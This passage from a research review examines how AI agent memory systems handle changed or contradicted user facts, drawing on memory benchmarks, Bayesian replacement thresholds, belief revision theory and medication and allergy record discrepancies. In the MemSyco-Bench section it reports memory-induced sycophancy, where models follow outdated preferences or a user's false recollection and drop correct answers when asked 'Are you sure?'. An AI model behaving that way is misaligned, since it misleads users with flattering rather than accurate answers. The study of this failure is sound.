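In a small test on 150 of the facts, Murshed also ran three existing memory systems, with Qwen as the only answering model and no dates shown. For comparison, plain similarity search led to 57% correct answers, and overwriting with perfect matching led to 100%.

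With full names, an older release of Mem0, which still updates and deletes memories, reached 72%, while a newer release, which only adds them, reached 63%. With short names the order reversed, to 50% for the older release and 58% for the newer one, so the update step helped only when the system could recognise what to update. Even with full names, the update step often labelled a memory as updated without changing its text. A stronger model fixed this. After Murshed adjusted the extraction prompt to accept facts about people other than the user, correct answers rose from 67% when Qwen made the update decisions to 81% when GLM-4.6 made them.

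Graphiti, the program Zep is built on, detected changes well, marking 157 facts as invalid in a stream that contained 179 real replacements. But its default search ignored those marks when ranking results and returned invalid facts together with valid ones, and Qwen answered only 59% of the questions correctly. When Murshed used the marks Graphiti had already stored to move the valid facts to the top, Qwen's accuracy rose to 89%.

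LangMem, a memory library from the software company LangChain, updates entries in place. It scored 83% when Qwen decided what to update and 61% when GLM-4.6, a larger model, did. GLM-4.6 combined separate statements into career histories that named several teams or offices and sometimes continued past 2020, where the data ends. These histories were often true, but they made it harder to pick out the value that the test counted as current.

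### A test in which the newer fact wins by rule

StaleBench at least uses changes that really happened, while those in FactConsolidation, another widely used test, are fictional. FactConsolidation is part of MemoryAgentBench, a set of memory tests that Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025) present in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*. They took pairs of statements from an earlier dataset, each a true fact and a rewritten, false version of it. They numbered the statements, placed the false version after the true one, and joined many pairs into texts of up to 262,000 tokens. They told the agent that "newer facts have larger serial numbers" and that it must settle conflicts in favour of the newest.

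Some questions need a single fact, such as the country where a tool originated, and others need a chain of facts, such as the place where a person's spouse died. On the longest texts, Mem0 correctly answered 18% of the single-fact questions and 2% of the chained ones, and Zep answered 7% and 3%. GPT-4o, given as much of the text as fit in its context window, answered 60% and 5%. The best model in the comparison, GPT-5-mini, answered 78% and 28%. To save costs, Hu and colleagues fed the text to Mem0 and Zep in pieces eight times as long as those they gave most other systems, which may partly explain the two systems' low scores.

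Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, got much better results by splitting the job between a language model and ordinary code. Their program fetches ten statements by keyword search and asks the model to list every one that matches the question, with its serial number, but not to choose between them. The code then picks the statement with the highest number. For chained questions, the program repeats these steps at each link. On the longest texts, it correctly answered 82% of single-fact questions and 27% of chained ones with GPT-4o-mini, and 93% and 41% with GPT-4o.

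Most of the gain came from having the model list the competing statements first, and the rule that picks the highest number added little. Over all text lengths, GPT-4o-mini answered 67% of single-fact questions correctly when it read the ten statements and replied directly, and 78% with the two-step method. When Reddy and Challaram kept the listing step but let the model choose the newest candidate, it still scored 76%. The two-step method brought no improvement on LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories. It correctly answered 26 of 45 questions about changed facts, against 29 for a direct reply, a difference that could easily be chance.

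The way researchers build tests like these rewards recency. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) points out that choosing the statement with the highest serial number in FactConsolidation is always correct if the system has extracted the facts accurately. Yet the newer statement in each pair is false in the real world. If statement 12 puts the Eiffel Tower in Paris and statement 871 puts it in Rome, the expected answer is Rome, and an agent that recognised the error and answered Paris would lose a point. *CMI-Mem* (2026) explains that the answers are deliberately false so that scores reflect what the agent has stored, not what the model already knew. This is a sensible way to test whether an agent applies updates, but a perfect score doesn't show that the agent can tell an update from a mistake.

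An agent can score well without overwriting anything. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) reports that simple stores got all 100 single-fact questions right on the shorter texts, even though their update functions never ran. The marking scheme was lenient and only required the answer to appear somewhere in the top ten entries.

StaleBench also favours the newest statement by design, as Murshed acknowledges, because each fact arrives when it becomes true and the last version is always the current one. In one experiment, Murshed took the entries that the newer Mem0 release had returned and kept only the newest one about each person or organisation, which raised correct answers from 63% to 99%. Keeping only the oldest one reduced them to under 1%. If the later statements were false, one would expect the oldest entries to produce more correct answers than the newest.

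### Updating as the conversation grows

Patel used 78 LongMemEval questions about changed facts to test whether agents keep up when they can't reread every conversation. In one condition, the model saw the relevant conversations in full. In the other, it answered only from its own notes, which were limited to 300 characters and rewritten after each conversation. GPT-5.4 answered 92% of the questions correctly with the full text and 77% from its notes. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini answered 82% correctly with the full text and 63% from its notes.

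Much of the loss came from missing facts rather than outdated ones. When asked where Rachel had moved, for example, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her, although her move to the suburbs had come up in an earlier conversation. Repeatedly rewriting a short note is also a form of overwriting, and each rewrite can drop facts that nobody has contradicted.

The notes got worse as the history grew. On 25 of the questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 68% to 28% when Patel increased the history from about two conversations to about 48, nearly all of them irrelevant to the question. Accuracy stayed at 28% when Patel allowed proportionally longer notes, of about 7,150 characters. Patel also trained a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, by rewarding it for answering with current values in artificial conversations. Its score on the real ones rose from 7 to 13 correct answers out of 78, but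 this was a single training run, and the gain is too small to rule out luck.

An agent can answer more questions correctly if it updates its memory than if it only adds to it. *Does Memory Need Graphs?* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on HaluMem, a benchmark with many changes to users' details. One store only added entries, while the other could also update an old entry or discard a new one as unnecessary. In one configuration, allowing updates and discards raised the share of correct answers from 28% to 51%. Recall, the share of relevant facts that the system captured, rose from 73% to 81%, but precision, the share of memories that were accurate, fell from 94% to 88%.

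This is good evidence for maintaining a memory instead of just adding to it, at least with the small model tested, Llama 3.1 8B. It isn't evidence for deletion, which Hu, Wei and colleagues left out because earlier research had found it unnecessary. They also didn't separate the effect of updating from that of discarding. Only 14% of the updates were correct by the benchmark's standard, so an agent can evidently give better answers overall while damaging some of its entries. That trade is reasonable for restaurant preferences but much less so for allergies.

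### Changes that users only imply

A rule that favours the newest statement takes effect only when the system detects a conflict, and users often don't state the conflict. *STALE* presents 400 scenarios of this kind. In one, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day and, months later, says they broke a leg playing basketball. The user hasn't mentioned the commute again, but an assistant planning next week's journeys shouldn't suggest cycling.

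In half of the scenarios, the new statement concerns the same attribute as the old one, such as when the user mentions setting up utilities in a new city. In the other half, as with the broken leg, a change in one part of the user's life affects another. Each scenario comes with three questions. The first is a direct question about whether the old fact still holds. The second is worded as if the old fact were still true, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request, such as one for a commuting plan, that the assistant can handle well only if it accounts for the change.

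Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from February 2026, did best among the general models, answering 55% correctly. When the old and new statements concerned the same attribute, it recognised the change 92% of the time if asked directly, but only 30% if the question assumed the old fact. Mem0 scored 8% overall and Zep 6%. Both use GPT-4o-mini, which scored about the same (9%) without any memory system.

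The new information had usually reached the store. LightMem, which scored highest among the existing memory systems at 18%, retrieved the new evidence for 78% of the questions that asked about the old fact or assumed it. The failure came earlier, when the system stored the new statement. The old entry was available to it in 61% of cases, but it marked only 3% of those old entries as needing an update.

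The researchers' prototype, CUPMem, raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 9% to 68%. When new information arrives, CUPMem also searches for memories it might indirectly affect. For example, if the user reports a broken leg, it checks entries about their commute. A language model then classifies each old entry as active, historical, replaced by a new value, or unresolved. CUPMem was much better than Gemini at rejecting questions based on an outdated assumption, but worse at ordinary requests, where it succeeded in 32% of the same-attribute scenarios and 43% of the others.

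*STALE* supports updating memory, but not a rule of always preferring the user's newest statement. The request for a bike maintenance plan is newer than the report of the broken leg, so that rule would lead the agent to assume the user is cycling to work again. The injury doesn't justify deleting the commute from memory either, because the leg will probably heal and the user may want to ride again. Until then, the agent needs to remember that the user normally cycles to work but currently can't.

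## When the newest statement is not the best evidence

StaleBench and FactConsolidation both count the later statement as correct, so an agent can score well on them without weighing any evidence. In real use, whether an agent should replace an old fact depends on how likely the fact is to be true after the user contradicts it, and on how much harm would come from wrongly keeping or wrongly replacing it.

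### A rule for replacing a fact

Let H be the claim that the old fact still holds, and let S be the event that the user makes the new statement. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for adjusting a probability to new evidence, gives

P(H | S) = P(S | H) · P(H) / [P(S | H) · P(H) + P(S | not H) · P(not H)].

P(H) is the prior, the chance that the old fact held just before the user spoke. P(S | H) is the chance that the user would make the statement if the old fact still holds, and P(S | not H) is the chance that they would make it if the fact no longer holds or never did.

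Now suppose that acting on the old fact when it is false costs a, and that dropping it when it is true costs b. Write p for P(H | S). Keeping the fact costs (1 − p) · a on average and dropping it costs p · b, so keeping it is cheaper when

p > a / (a + b).

If wrongly dropping the older fact is as bad as wrongly keeping it, the agent should go with whichever statement is more likely to be true, so the threshold for keeping the older fact is a probability of one half. The worse it is to drop a true fact, the lower the threshold.

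The numbers below are invented, apart from the results calculated from them.

| | "Lives in Bristol", then "moved to Leeds" | "Allergic to penicillin", then "no allergies" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the old fact held beforehand | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Chance of the new statement if the old fact still holds | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| Chance of the new statement if it doesn't | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Cost of acting on the old fact when it is false (a) | 1 | 1 |
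| Cost of dropping the old fact when it is true (b) | 1 | 100 |
| **Chance that the old fact still holds** | about 2% | about 49% |
| **Threshold for keeping it** | 50% | about 1% |
| **Decision** | Replace | Keep |

For the city, the two products are 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.004 and 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, and the first is about 2% of their sum (0.004 / 0.194). For the allergy, they are 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, and the first is about 49% of their sum (0.09 / 0.185).

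Even in the allergy example, the newest statement is slightly more likely to be right than the old one. An agent that chose the likelier statement would clear the allergy and be wrong nearly half the time. That error rate is unacceptable because wrongly clearing an allergy is more harmful than wrongly keeping one.

Odds make it easier to see how much depends on the invented numbers. The odds on the old fact after the statement equal the odds before it times P(S | H) / P(S | not H), and the agent should replace the fact when the result falls below a / b. The odds on Bristol start at 4 to 1 and need to fall below 1 to 1, so someone who has moved must be more than 4 times as likely to make the statement as someone who hasn't. In the example, they are 190 times as likely. The odds on the allergy start at 9 to 1 and need to fall below 1 to 100, so someone without the allergy must be more than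 900 times as likely to say "No allergies" as someone with it, but in the example they are only 9.5 times as likely.

Moderate changes to the numbers wouldn't alter either decision. With the other values unchanged, a denial would justify clearing the allergy only if fewer than about one in 950 allergic people denied it by mistake. If one in ten still did, keeping the allergy would be right even if wrongly clearing it were only 6% worse than wrongly keeping it. Actual error rates have to come from studies that compare patients with their records.

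The chance of a false statement has to cover every way the new entry could arise while the old fact still holds. For the city, that includes a slip of the tongue, a line of fiction, and a brother's move that the system recorded as the user's. For the allergy, the chance depends heavily on what the user was asked. If the agent had just asked about food, a user with a penicillin allergy might say "no allergies" almost as readily as anyone else. Raising the chance from 0.1 to 0.9 leaves the probability of the allergy at about 90%, the same as before the user spoke.

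When a user repeatedly denies an allergy, the later denials add little evidence to the first, because a user who has forgotten a childhood reaction in June will still have forgotten it in July. An agent that counted each denial as independent evidence would wrongly put the odds of the allergy below 1 to 100 after the fourth.

The agent can also ask the user. In the allergy example, keeping the entry has an average loss of about 0.5, and dropping it about 49, so a question that settled the matter would be worth up to 0.5, or half the loss from an unnecessary warning. In the city example, a question would be worth only 0.02. A question about a drug allergy is easily worth the interruption, but asking "Are you sure you've moved?" every time would annoy the user. If the user doesn't know the answer, the agent should keep the allergy entry.

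### What belief revision theory assumes

An agent that always accepts the newest statement acts as if P(S | H), the probability that a user contradicts a fact that is still true, were zero. The old fact's probability then drops to zero whatever its prior, so the agent replaces the fact regardless of how harmful a mistake would be.

The dominant theory of rational belief change makes much the same assumption. It is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets out its six basic postulates for revision. The one called Success requires an agent to believe any new sentence it receives. If K is the set of everything the agent believes and K * p is the set after revising by p, then

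p ∈ K * p.

The standard way to carry out such a revision has two steps, known together as the Levi identity:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

To accept a new statement, the agent first gives up enough of its beliefs that the rest no longer contradict the statement, then adds it. Mem0's 2025 algorithm took the first step when it deleted a contradicted memory.

AGM lets an agent rank its beliefs by how reluctant it should be to give them up, a ranking called entrenchment. When the agent could restore consistency in several ways, it gives up the least entrenched beliefs first. But entrenchment never protects a belief from a new sentence that directly contradicts it. An agent that ranked the penicillin allergy above everything else it believed about the user would still have to drop it on hearing "no allergies".

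According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Success is the most controversial of the six postulates, partly because an agent may reasonably find some statements too implausible to ever accept.

An agent that uses probabilities has the same problem if it treats the content of a statement as established. Bayes' rule assigns a probability of 1 to what the agent has learned and 0 to its opposite, and no later use of the rule can raise a probability from 0. An agent that "learns" that the user has no allergies could therefore never believe in the allergy again. The calculation above avoids this because the agent learns only that the user *said* "no allergies", which leaves the probability of the allergy at 49%, and further evidence can still change it.

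In 1997, Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed a postulate for agents that revise their beliefs more than once. If a second statement contradicts the first, the agent should end up with the beliefs it would have had if it had never heard the first. Suppose the user says in June that they have no allergies and takes it back in July. An agent that followed the postulate would again believe everything it had believed before June, including that the user had hives as a child. A memory system that deleted the penicillin entry in June can recover only what the user repeats in July.

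AGM also assumes that the world stays the same while the agent learns about it. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, Katsuno and Mendelzon argued that no single set of postulates suits every application, and that AGM's must be "drastically modified" to describe a changing world. One method they proposed is to attach a time to each belief. The agent can then accept both "lives in Bristol" in March and "lives in Leeds" in June. If the user says in June that they never lived in Bristol, that claim also covers March, so it conflicts with the old entry.

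Attaching times to the statements doesn't settle the allergy case. "Allergic to penicillin" in March and "no allergies" in June are also compatible, so an agent that treats every new statement as an update would conclude that the allergy had ended. An agent that treats the denial as a revision would conclude that the allergy had never existed. Both agents accept the denial, and "not H" covers both conclusions, so the replacement rule determines only whether an agent should keep acting on the allergy. If it should not, it still has to work out whether to keep the entry as history or withdraw it as a mistake.

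*A knowledge based framework for belief change part II* (1994) argues that Katsuno and Mendelzon's account of update depends on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in artificial intelligence.

### Revision that can say no

Some theories drop Success and let an agent reject what it hears. They are called non-prioritized revision because the new sentence doesn't automatically take priority over the old ones. Hansson's *A Survey of non-Prioritized Belief Revision* (1999) reviews many of them. Several translate easily into designs for agent memory.

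The simplest method is screened revision, which Makinson proposed in 1997. The agent has a set of core beliefs and rejects any new sentence that is inconsistent with them. If drug allergies were core beliefs, a passing remark could not remove one, but a negative allergy test could not remove one either unless someone first took that allergy out of the core.

Credibility-limited revision looks at the new sentence instead. The agent has a set C of sentences it regards as credible, and the rule is

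K ? p = K * p if p is in C, and K otherwise.

A designer might count "an allergist tested me in May and the result was negative" as credible, but not a bare "no allergies". The theory doesn't specify how to choose C, but one way is to use the replacement rule and count a statement as credible if it is strong enough evidence to bring the old fact below its threshold. C would then depend on the fact at stake, so a casual remark could replace a stored city but not a stored allergy.

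A drawback of this kind of revision for agent memory is that a rejected sentence leaves no trace. The agent couldn't later notice that the user had denied the allergy to three different people, or ask about the denial at a better moment. An agent should therefore save the denial as something the user said on a particular date, even if it keeps acting on the allergy.

In selective revision, the agent can accept part of a statement. It first replaces p with a weaker sentence f(p), which in the intended cases follows logically from p, and then revises by that:

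K ∘ p = K * f(p).

"No allergies" implies the weaker statement "no food allergies". If the user was answering a question about dinner, an agent could accept only the weaker statement and keep the penicillin entry. The user probably meant the weaker statement, and both it and the penicillin entry can be true.

Semi-revision comes closest to how an add-only memory works. The agent adds the new sentence to the old ones, even if it contradicts them, and then restores consistency by giving up either the new sentence or some of the old ones. Mem0's 2026 version takes only the first step when it stores a fact and leaves the second until the user asks a question.

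### Six memory systems and a false later statement

Tao and colleagues tested how existing memory systems handle conflicting statements when the newer one is sometimes wrong. Their benchmark, MemConflict, follows 12 invented users through an average of 52 conversations (about 204,000 tokens) each. It contains three types of conflict. In some, the user's situation really changes. In others, the user states a fact that can't change, such as a birthplace, then states it incorrectly 10 to 45 conversations later. In the rest, the user has two preferences that apply under different conditions. The conversations in between often mention similar facts about other people, which makes the right entry harder to find.

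The researchers ask the system about a conflict immediately after the conversation that creates it. They tested Mem0, Letta, LangMem and three other systems. Of the other three, A-Mem links memories like a set of notes, Memobase keeps a profile and a timeline for each user, and MemOS manages memories much as an operating system manages a computer's resources.

| System | Correct when the situation really changed | Correct when the later statement was false | Correct when both held under different conditions |
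|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 38% | 44% | 84% |
| Memobase | 41% | 42% | 24% |
| A-Mem | 36% | 26% | 71% |
| Letta | 40% | 22% | 84% |
| LangMem | 50% | 19% | 16% |
| Mem0 | 12% | 19% | 77% |

LangMem did best on real changes but tied with Mem0 for last place on false later statements, and it was the worst at keeping two preferences apart. One would expect these results from a system that readily replaces old entries with new ones. Its retrieval results are consistent with this, since the correct memory was among its top three results for 78% of the questions about real changes but only 32% of those about false later statements. LangMem updates entries in place, so it may have overwritten many of the true statements. However, poor ranking could produce the same result, and Tao and colleagues measured what the systems retrieved, not what they had deleted.

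A preference for newer statements can't explain Mem0's scores, because it would have helped on questions about real changes, where Mem0 did worst. Mem0 retrieved the correct memory for only 20% of those questions. Letta, by contrast, often retrieved the right evidence and still answered incorrectly. On questions involving false statements, it retrieved the true statement 42% of the time but answered only 22% correctly.

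The systems were also poor at detecting conflicts. When asked whether the conversations contained contradictory information about a fixed fact, the best system, A-Mem, recognised the contradiction 25% of the time. Memobase did so only 7% of the time, although it had the second-best score for giving the true value. A system can therefore answer correctly without detecting the conflict, perhaps because it never stored the false statement.

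### How could a system know which statement was false?

A system tested on MemConflict has only the conversations as evidence. In their instructions for generating the data, the researchers ask for a plausible false value and don't ask for any hint in the dialogue that the user has made a mistake.

Without such a hint, if a user has given two different birthplaces, each is equally likely to be right. Suppose the user misstates their birthplace with probability e on any given occasion. The chance that the first statement is right and the second wrong is (1 − e) · e, and the chance of the reverse is the same.

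The sensible response would be to point out the conflict and ask the user about it. Under the scoring instructions, an answer is correct only if it agrees with the reference answer, so a system that asked would presumably lose the point. The separate question about contradictions gives some credit for noticing the conflict.

A system that found both statements and picked one at random would be right about half the time, but all six systems scored lower. Some of the shortfall comes from failing to find the true statement at all, and a system that had overwritten it couldn't report that there were two statements.

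In practice, an agent might have other evidence. The user might have mentioned their birthplace several times, or given one version while filling in a passport form and the other while joking with a friend. Tao and colleagues recommend storing each memory's source and the period and conditions under which it applies, and verifying memories before answering. They didn't test whether this would raise the scores, and an agent would need a separate scoring rule to weigh sources against each other.

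MemConflict also leaves out facts like the allergy, which can change but which a user can also deny by mistake. Its false statements are only about facts that can't change, so every later statement in it about a changeable fact is true.

### Why updating takes more than recency

Even when the newest statement is right, an agent has to follow it as well as identify it. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which remembered information influences an answer too much. It treats this as a form of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with a user's views at the expense of accuracy. One of its five tasks gives the agent a preference that the user has since changed and checks whether the agent follows the current one.

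Memory systems often made this task harder. One of the models tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answered 78% of the questions correctly when it could read the whole conversation, but 57% with Mem0 and 51% with LightMem. It followed the outdated preference in 16% of its answers with the whole conversation, but 41% with Mem0 and 49% with LightMem.

A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, was right 53% of the time when Mem0 retrieved only the updated preference and 26% when it retrieved both the old and updated versions. With A-Mem, the model received both versions in 99% of cases and was right in only 24%. The groups contain different questions, so some of the gap may reflect their difficulty, but it fits Murshed's finding that outdated entries make answers worse when the model can't tell which entry is current.

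In a subtler failure, a user who had once been interested in the texts and rhythms of the Pacific Islands now wanted to learn the theory of Indian classical music. The agent recognised the new preference and recommended suitable material, but kept relating it to the old interest. Xiang and colleagues conclude that "memory updates therefore require more than recency" and that a system should mark old memories as active, replaced, contradicted or historical only.

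This conclusion comes from reading individual answers, and the researchers didn't test a system with such labels. The newer preference was always the right one in this task, so the results support favouring new statements about preferences. The proposed labels would still help with the allergy. The agent knows only that the user has denied the allergy, and "contradicted" records that without implying that the allergy has ended, as "replaced" would.

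A false statement in memory can also distort answers to questions unrelated to the user. In a preliminary experiment, Xiang and colleagues preceded factual questions with a user's mistaken recollection, such as having learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56% to 40%. The model could draw on its training for these general-knowledge questions, but for a question about a particular user's allergies, it has only the memory store and whatever records the agent can reach.

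The researchers tried two simple remedies on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One was an instruction to use preferences only where appropriate and not to let them override evidence. When the model could read the whole conversation, this raised accuracy by 32 percentage points on questions where a user's preference conflicted with the evidence. But it lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points on questions that called for personal advice. The same warning applied to every memory, whether it was a taste in films or a claim that needed checking, so the model ignored preferences it should have used.

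The other remedy was to show the model its answer again and ask, "Are you sure?" Average accuracy fell by 27 points when the model was given the whole conversation, and by 10 to 28 points with the three memory systems tested. The question gave the model no new evidence, so under Bayes' rule it had no reason to change the odds. An agent that doubts a user's "no allergies" would need to ask the user, or look for a prescription, a test result or a clinical record.

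## Why patients and medical records disagree

A clinical record is the health information that care providers keep about a patient, usually in an electronic health record. Checking a remark such as "no allergies" against this record can mislead, because clinical records are wrong surprisingly often, even though trained people maintain them and some entries are based on tests. Sometimes a patient and a record also seem to contradict each other when both are right.

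### Prescribed and taken are different facts

Suppose a user tells an agent in January, "My doctor has put me on lisinopril," a common blood pressure drug. In June the user writes, "I've stopped taking lisinopril, it made me cough." An agent that overwrites replaces "User takes lisinopril" with "User does not take lisinopril". The new entry is true, but the agent no longer has a record that a doctor prescribed the drug, and that doctor may still believe the user is taking it.

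If the user's blood pressure is high at the next appointment, the doctor may conclude that lisinopril isn't working well enough and raise the dose or add a second drug. A doctor who knew about the cough could try a different drug instead. An agent with both facts in memory could suggest that the user mention the cough. An agent that kept only the prescription would treat the user as still taking the drug, so it would do no better than one that kept only the latest remark.

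A memory system's wording of the facts determines whether it detects a conflict here. "User takes lisinopril" and "User has stopped taking lisinopril" contradict each other, while "Doctor prescribed lisinopril in January" and "User stopped taking lisinopril in June" don't. Zep's date ranges would correctly show that the user took the drug from January to June, but not whether the prescription is still active.

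The pharmacy records a third fact, that it dispensed the drug. Some patients never collect a prescription, and others collect it but don't take it. The reason for stopping matters too. A patient may have stopped lisinopril because the doctor told them to, because the tablets ran out, or because the drug gave them a cough. The doctor and patient agree about what the patient should be taking only in the first case.

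### Five kinds of clinical fact

| Fact | How fast it changes | Who is best placed to know it | Harm if a remark wrongly replaces it | Harm if a stale or false entry stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | Slowly, often fading over years | An allergist who has tested for it, and the patient for what the reaction was like | The patient takes a drug that could kill them | The patient gets a less suitable antibiotic |
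| Medicine | Within days | The patient for what they take, the prescriber for what they ordered | The agent misses a dangerous combination with a drug the patient still takes | A doctor raises the dose of a drug the patient has stopped |
| Diagnosis | Over months or years, if at all | The clinician for the condition, the patient for the symptoms | Someone with diabetes gets advice meant for people without it | A condition that doctors have ruled out keeps shaping the advice |
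| Test result | The result never changes, but what it measures can change within hours | The laboratory or clinic | Earlier results disappear, and the trend with them | A doctor sets a dose for kidneys that have since got worse |
| Past procedure | Never, once it has happened | The hospital that carried it out | The agent forgets a pacemaker when the user asks about an MRI scan | The agent warns about an implant that surgeons have since removed |

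A user's newer statement can't change a past test result or procedure. A blood pressure reading taken in June doesn't change what the reading was in March. If a user says "my kidneys are fine", the agent should store that alongside the laboratory results, not in place of them. If a user who once mentioned having a pacemaker later says they have never had surgery, either one statement is wrong or the user doesn't count having a pacemaker fitted as surgery. The hospital that fitted it has the best record, but a different hospital may have none.

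Diagnoses are harder, because patients and clinicians can use the same words differently. "I'm not diabetic any more" may mean that the user's blood sugar is normal because the medication is working. Patients also know about problems that nobody has written down. *Underutilization of information and knowledge in everyday medical practice* compared the medical histories that 45 patients at a German hospital gave to a computer program with the histories their doctors had taken. The computer histories included 160 problems, about 3.5 per patient, that the doctors' histories lacked, including uncontrolled high blood pressure.

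Agreement between a patient's own answers is weaker evidence. In *Phenomic profiles and disease patterns of 1.9 million participants*, a study of UK volunteers, the illnesses people reported closely matched the medicines they reported taking. But someone who was mistaken about an illness could easily have been mistaken about the medicine too.

### How often medication lists are wrong

*Discrepancies in prescribed medications* (Bosch-Lenders, Stoffers and colleagues, 2026) compared three medication lists for each of 751 Dutch patients aged 60 or over, who took an average of eight prescribed medicines. Two lists came from the patient's general practitioner and pharmacist. Nurses made the third by visiting patients at home and noting what they reported taking, without looking at the practice's list. The lists differed on at least one medicine for 72% of patients, and on 22% of all medicines.

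In about a third of the discrepancies, only the patient mentioned the medicine, and in another third the doses differed. The lists differed on about 16% of medicines with a fixed dose and schedule but 38% of those taken as needed. The researchers compared only the names of the as-needed medicines, so the real gap is probably wider. They suspect that patients gradually adjust these medicines to suit themselves and don't tell anyone. The data come from 2010 to 2012, but the researchers see little reason to expect much improvement since, because Dutch doctors and pharmacists still lack a common medication system.

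Records also fall behind the decisions of the doctors who are supposed to update them. García González, Teixeira-da-Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Discrepancies in Electronic Medical Prescriptions Found in a Hospital Emergency Department*, studied 1,131 patients in Salamanca. A pharmacist interviewed the patients or their carers, consulted other medical notes and compared the findings with Spain's electronic prescribing system. There were discrepancies for 64.5% of the patients. That figure excludes changes patients made on their own initiative, such as quitting lisinopril because of a cough.

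Wrong doses, frequencies or routes made up 44% of the discrepancies in Salamanca. Another 35% were drugs still on the list but no longer part of the patient's treatment, and 21% were drugs missing from the list. The more drugs a patient had, the less reliable the list was. It contained at least one discrepancy for 47% of patients with up to four drugs and 80% of those with ten or more.

*Discrepancies in patients' medication lists from pharmacies in Sweden* explains one way patients and records come to disagree. At the time of the patient interviews, information flowed only from doctors' records to the national prescription register. If a doctor changed a dose in the record without issuing a new prescription, the old dose stayed in the register. Including missing prescriptions, 78% of patients had at least one discrepancy. In Denmark, where doctors and hospitals share one medication record,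 *Medicines Reconciliation in the Emergency Department* still found discrepancies for 81 of 100 emergency patients.

Patients' own reports have gaps too. *Agreement Between Self‐Reported Antirheumatic Medications and Pharmaceutical Claims* compared questionnaires from 3,407 Australians with inflammatory arthritis with national dispensing data. Of the people who had collected a given disease-modifying drug, 69% to 96% reported taking it, depending on the drug. *Agreement between self-reports and statutory health insurance claims data on healthcare utilization* found that people with mental disorders under-reported their medicines, although the researchers counted blank answers as "no".

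How well patients and records agree also depends on the drug and on when they are compared. In *Agreement between Patient-reported Pain Medication Use and Electronic Medical Record Data*, which followed people through amputation surgery, the two sources agreed 92% of the time about anticonvulsants but only 68% of the time about acetaminophen (paracetamol). People can buy acetaminophen without a prescription, so the records may well have missed some of its use. Agreement about opioids was 84% before surgery, fell to 68% four months afterwards, when many patients were presumably changing their doses, and reached 92% after a year.

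These figures measure how often patients and records disagree, not how often either is wrong. Dispensing data show what patients collected, not what they swallowed, and the Dutch nurses could record only what patients told them. A patient's latest statement is often the best evidence available of what they are taking now, so an agent has good reason to believe a user who says "I've stopped taking lisinopril", but no reason to conclude from this that the doctor has cancelled the prescription.

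Mistakes in these lists can affect patients' care. *Involvement of Pharmacists in the Emergency Department to Correct Errors* found at least one error in doctors' medication histories for 93% of emergency patients. The histories had errors for about half the medicines involved in harmful drug events. A doctor who doesn't know that a patient takes a drug is unlikely to suspect it of causing harm, though these findings don't show that the errors caused the events.

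Pugh and colleagues criticise tests of medical agents for ignoring disagreements between patients and their records. Several tests score an agent only on how accurately it reads and edits the record, as though the record were always right. Pugh and colleagues call the resulting failure "protocol rigidity", in which an agent enforces an outdated entry. They contrast it with "hallucinated compliance", in which an agent accepts a patient's inaccurate report.

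### Penicillin allergies that testing disproves

Penicillin allergy entries are a clear example of records that deserve doubt. Dore, Otto and colleagues (2025) write in *Clearance of penicillin allergies via direct oral provocation testing (DOPT)* that 10% to 15% of people in the US report a penicillin allergy, but less than 1% have one. According to *Penicillin Allergy, Really?*, a German study, doctors often add the label early in a patient's life, sometimes because of a vague report of a childhood rash. The user who remembers getting hives as a small child is a fairly typical case.

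Molina-Molina, Garnica Velandia and colleagues (2024), in *Delabelling beta-lactam allergy*, drew a random sample of patients in Catalonia whose records listed an allergy to beta-lactams, the family of antibiotics that includes penicillin and amoxicillin, to test whether they were really allergic. Allergists took a detailed history from each of the 249 people who completed the study. Most then had skin tests, and those for whom it was safe took a supervised dose of the drug. Three quarters (186 people) turned out not to be allergic. Many of the selected patients couldn't be reached or declined to take part, so the share among all patients with this allergy on record could be somewhat different.

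Testing disproved 91% of the allergy labels for penicillin but only 56% of those for amoxicillin. The odds of a true allergy also fell by 44% with each decade since the reaction. Some true labels were imprecise. Of the 22 people with a confirmed allergy and a label for amoxicillin with clavulanic acid, 12 had reacted to the clavulanic acid.

Patients could supply some details that were often missing from their records. The date of the reaction was missing from 71% of the records, but only 2% of patients couldn't give one. The records contained enough information to judge the reaction's severity in 50 cases, and the allergists could judge it in 232 after talking to the patients. But 30 people with a penicillin label couldn't remember exactly which drug they had taken, and four named a different drug from the one in their record.

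These results make a penicillin allergy entry much weaker evidence than it looks. If an agent starts from a 9% chance that the label is true, instead of the invented 90% in the earlier example, and keeps the other numbers the same, a passing "no allergies" reduces the chance to about 1%, almost exactly the threshold for keeping the entry in that example. The calculation still depends on a guess about how often truly allergic people deny their allergy. Molina-Molina and colleagues started from people who already had a label, so we can't estimate that rate from their study.

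Keeping a false label can also do harm. Doctors who avoid penicillin often prescribe broad-spectrum antibiotics, which encourage resistant bacteria. Dore and colleagues cite research linking penicillin allergy labels to a 50% higher risk of infection after surgery and a 14% higher risk of death. These are associations, and people with a label may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't fully account for.

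A supervised test can often show in about an hour whether a patient is allergic to amoxicillin. Dore and colleagues reviewed 15 studies in which adults whose past reaction suggested they were at low risk swallowed a single 250 mg dose while staff who weren't allergy specialists watched for a reaction. Of 1,786 patients, 66 (3.7%) reacted, mostly with rashes, and none needed epinephrine (adrenaline). The result doesn't apply to people with a history of severe reactions, and researchers may have favoured the safest candidates within the low-risk group.

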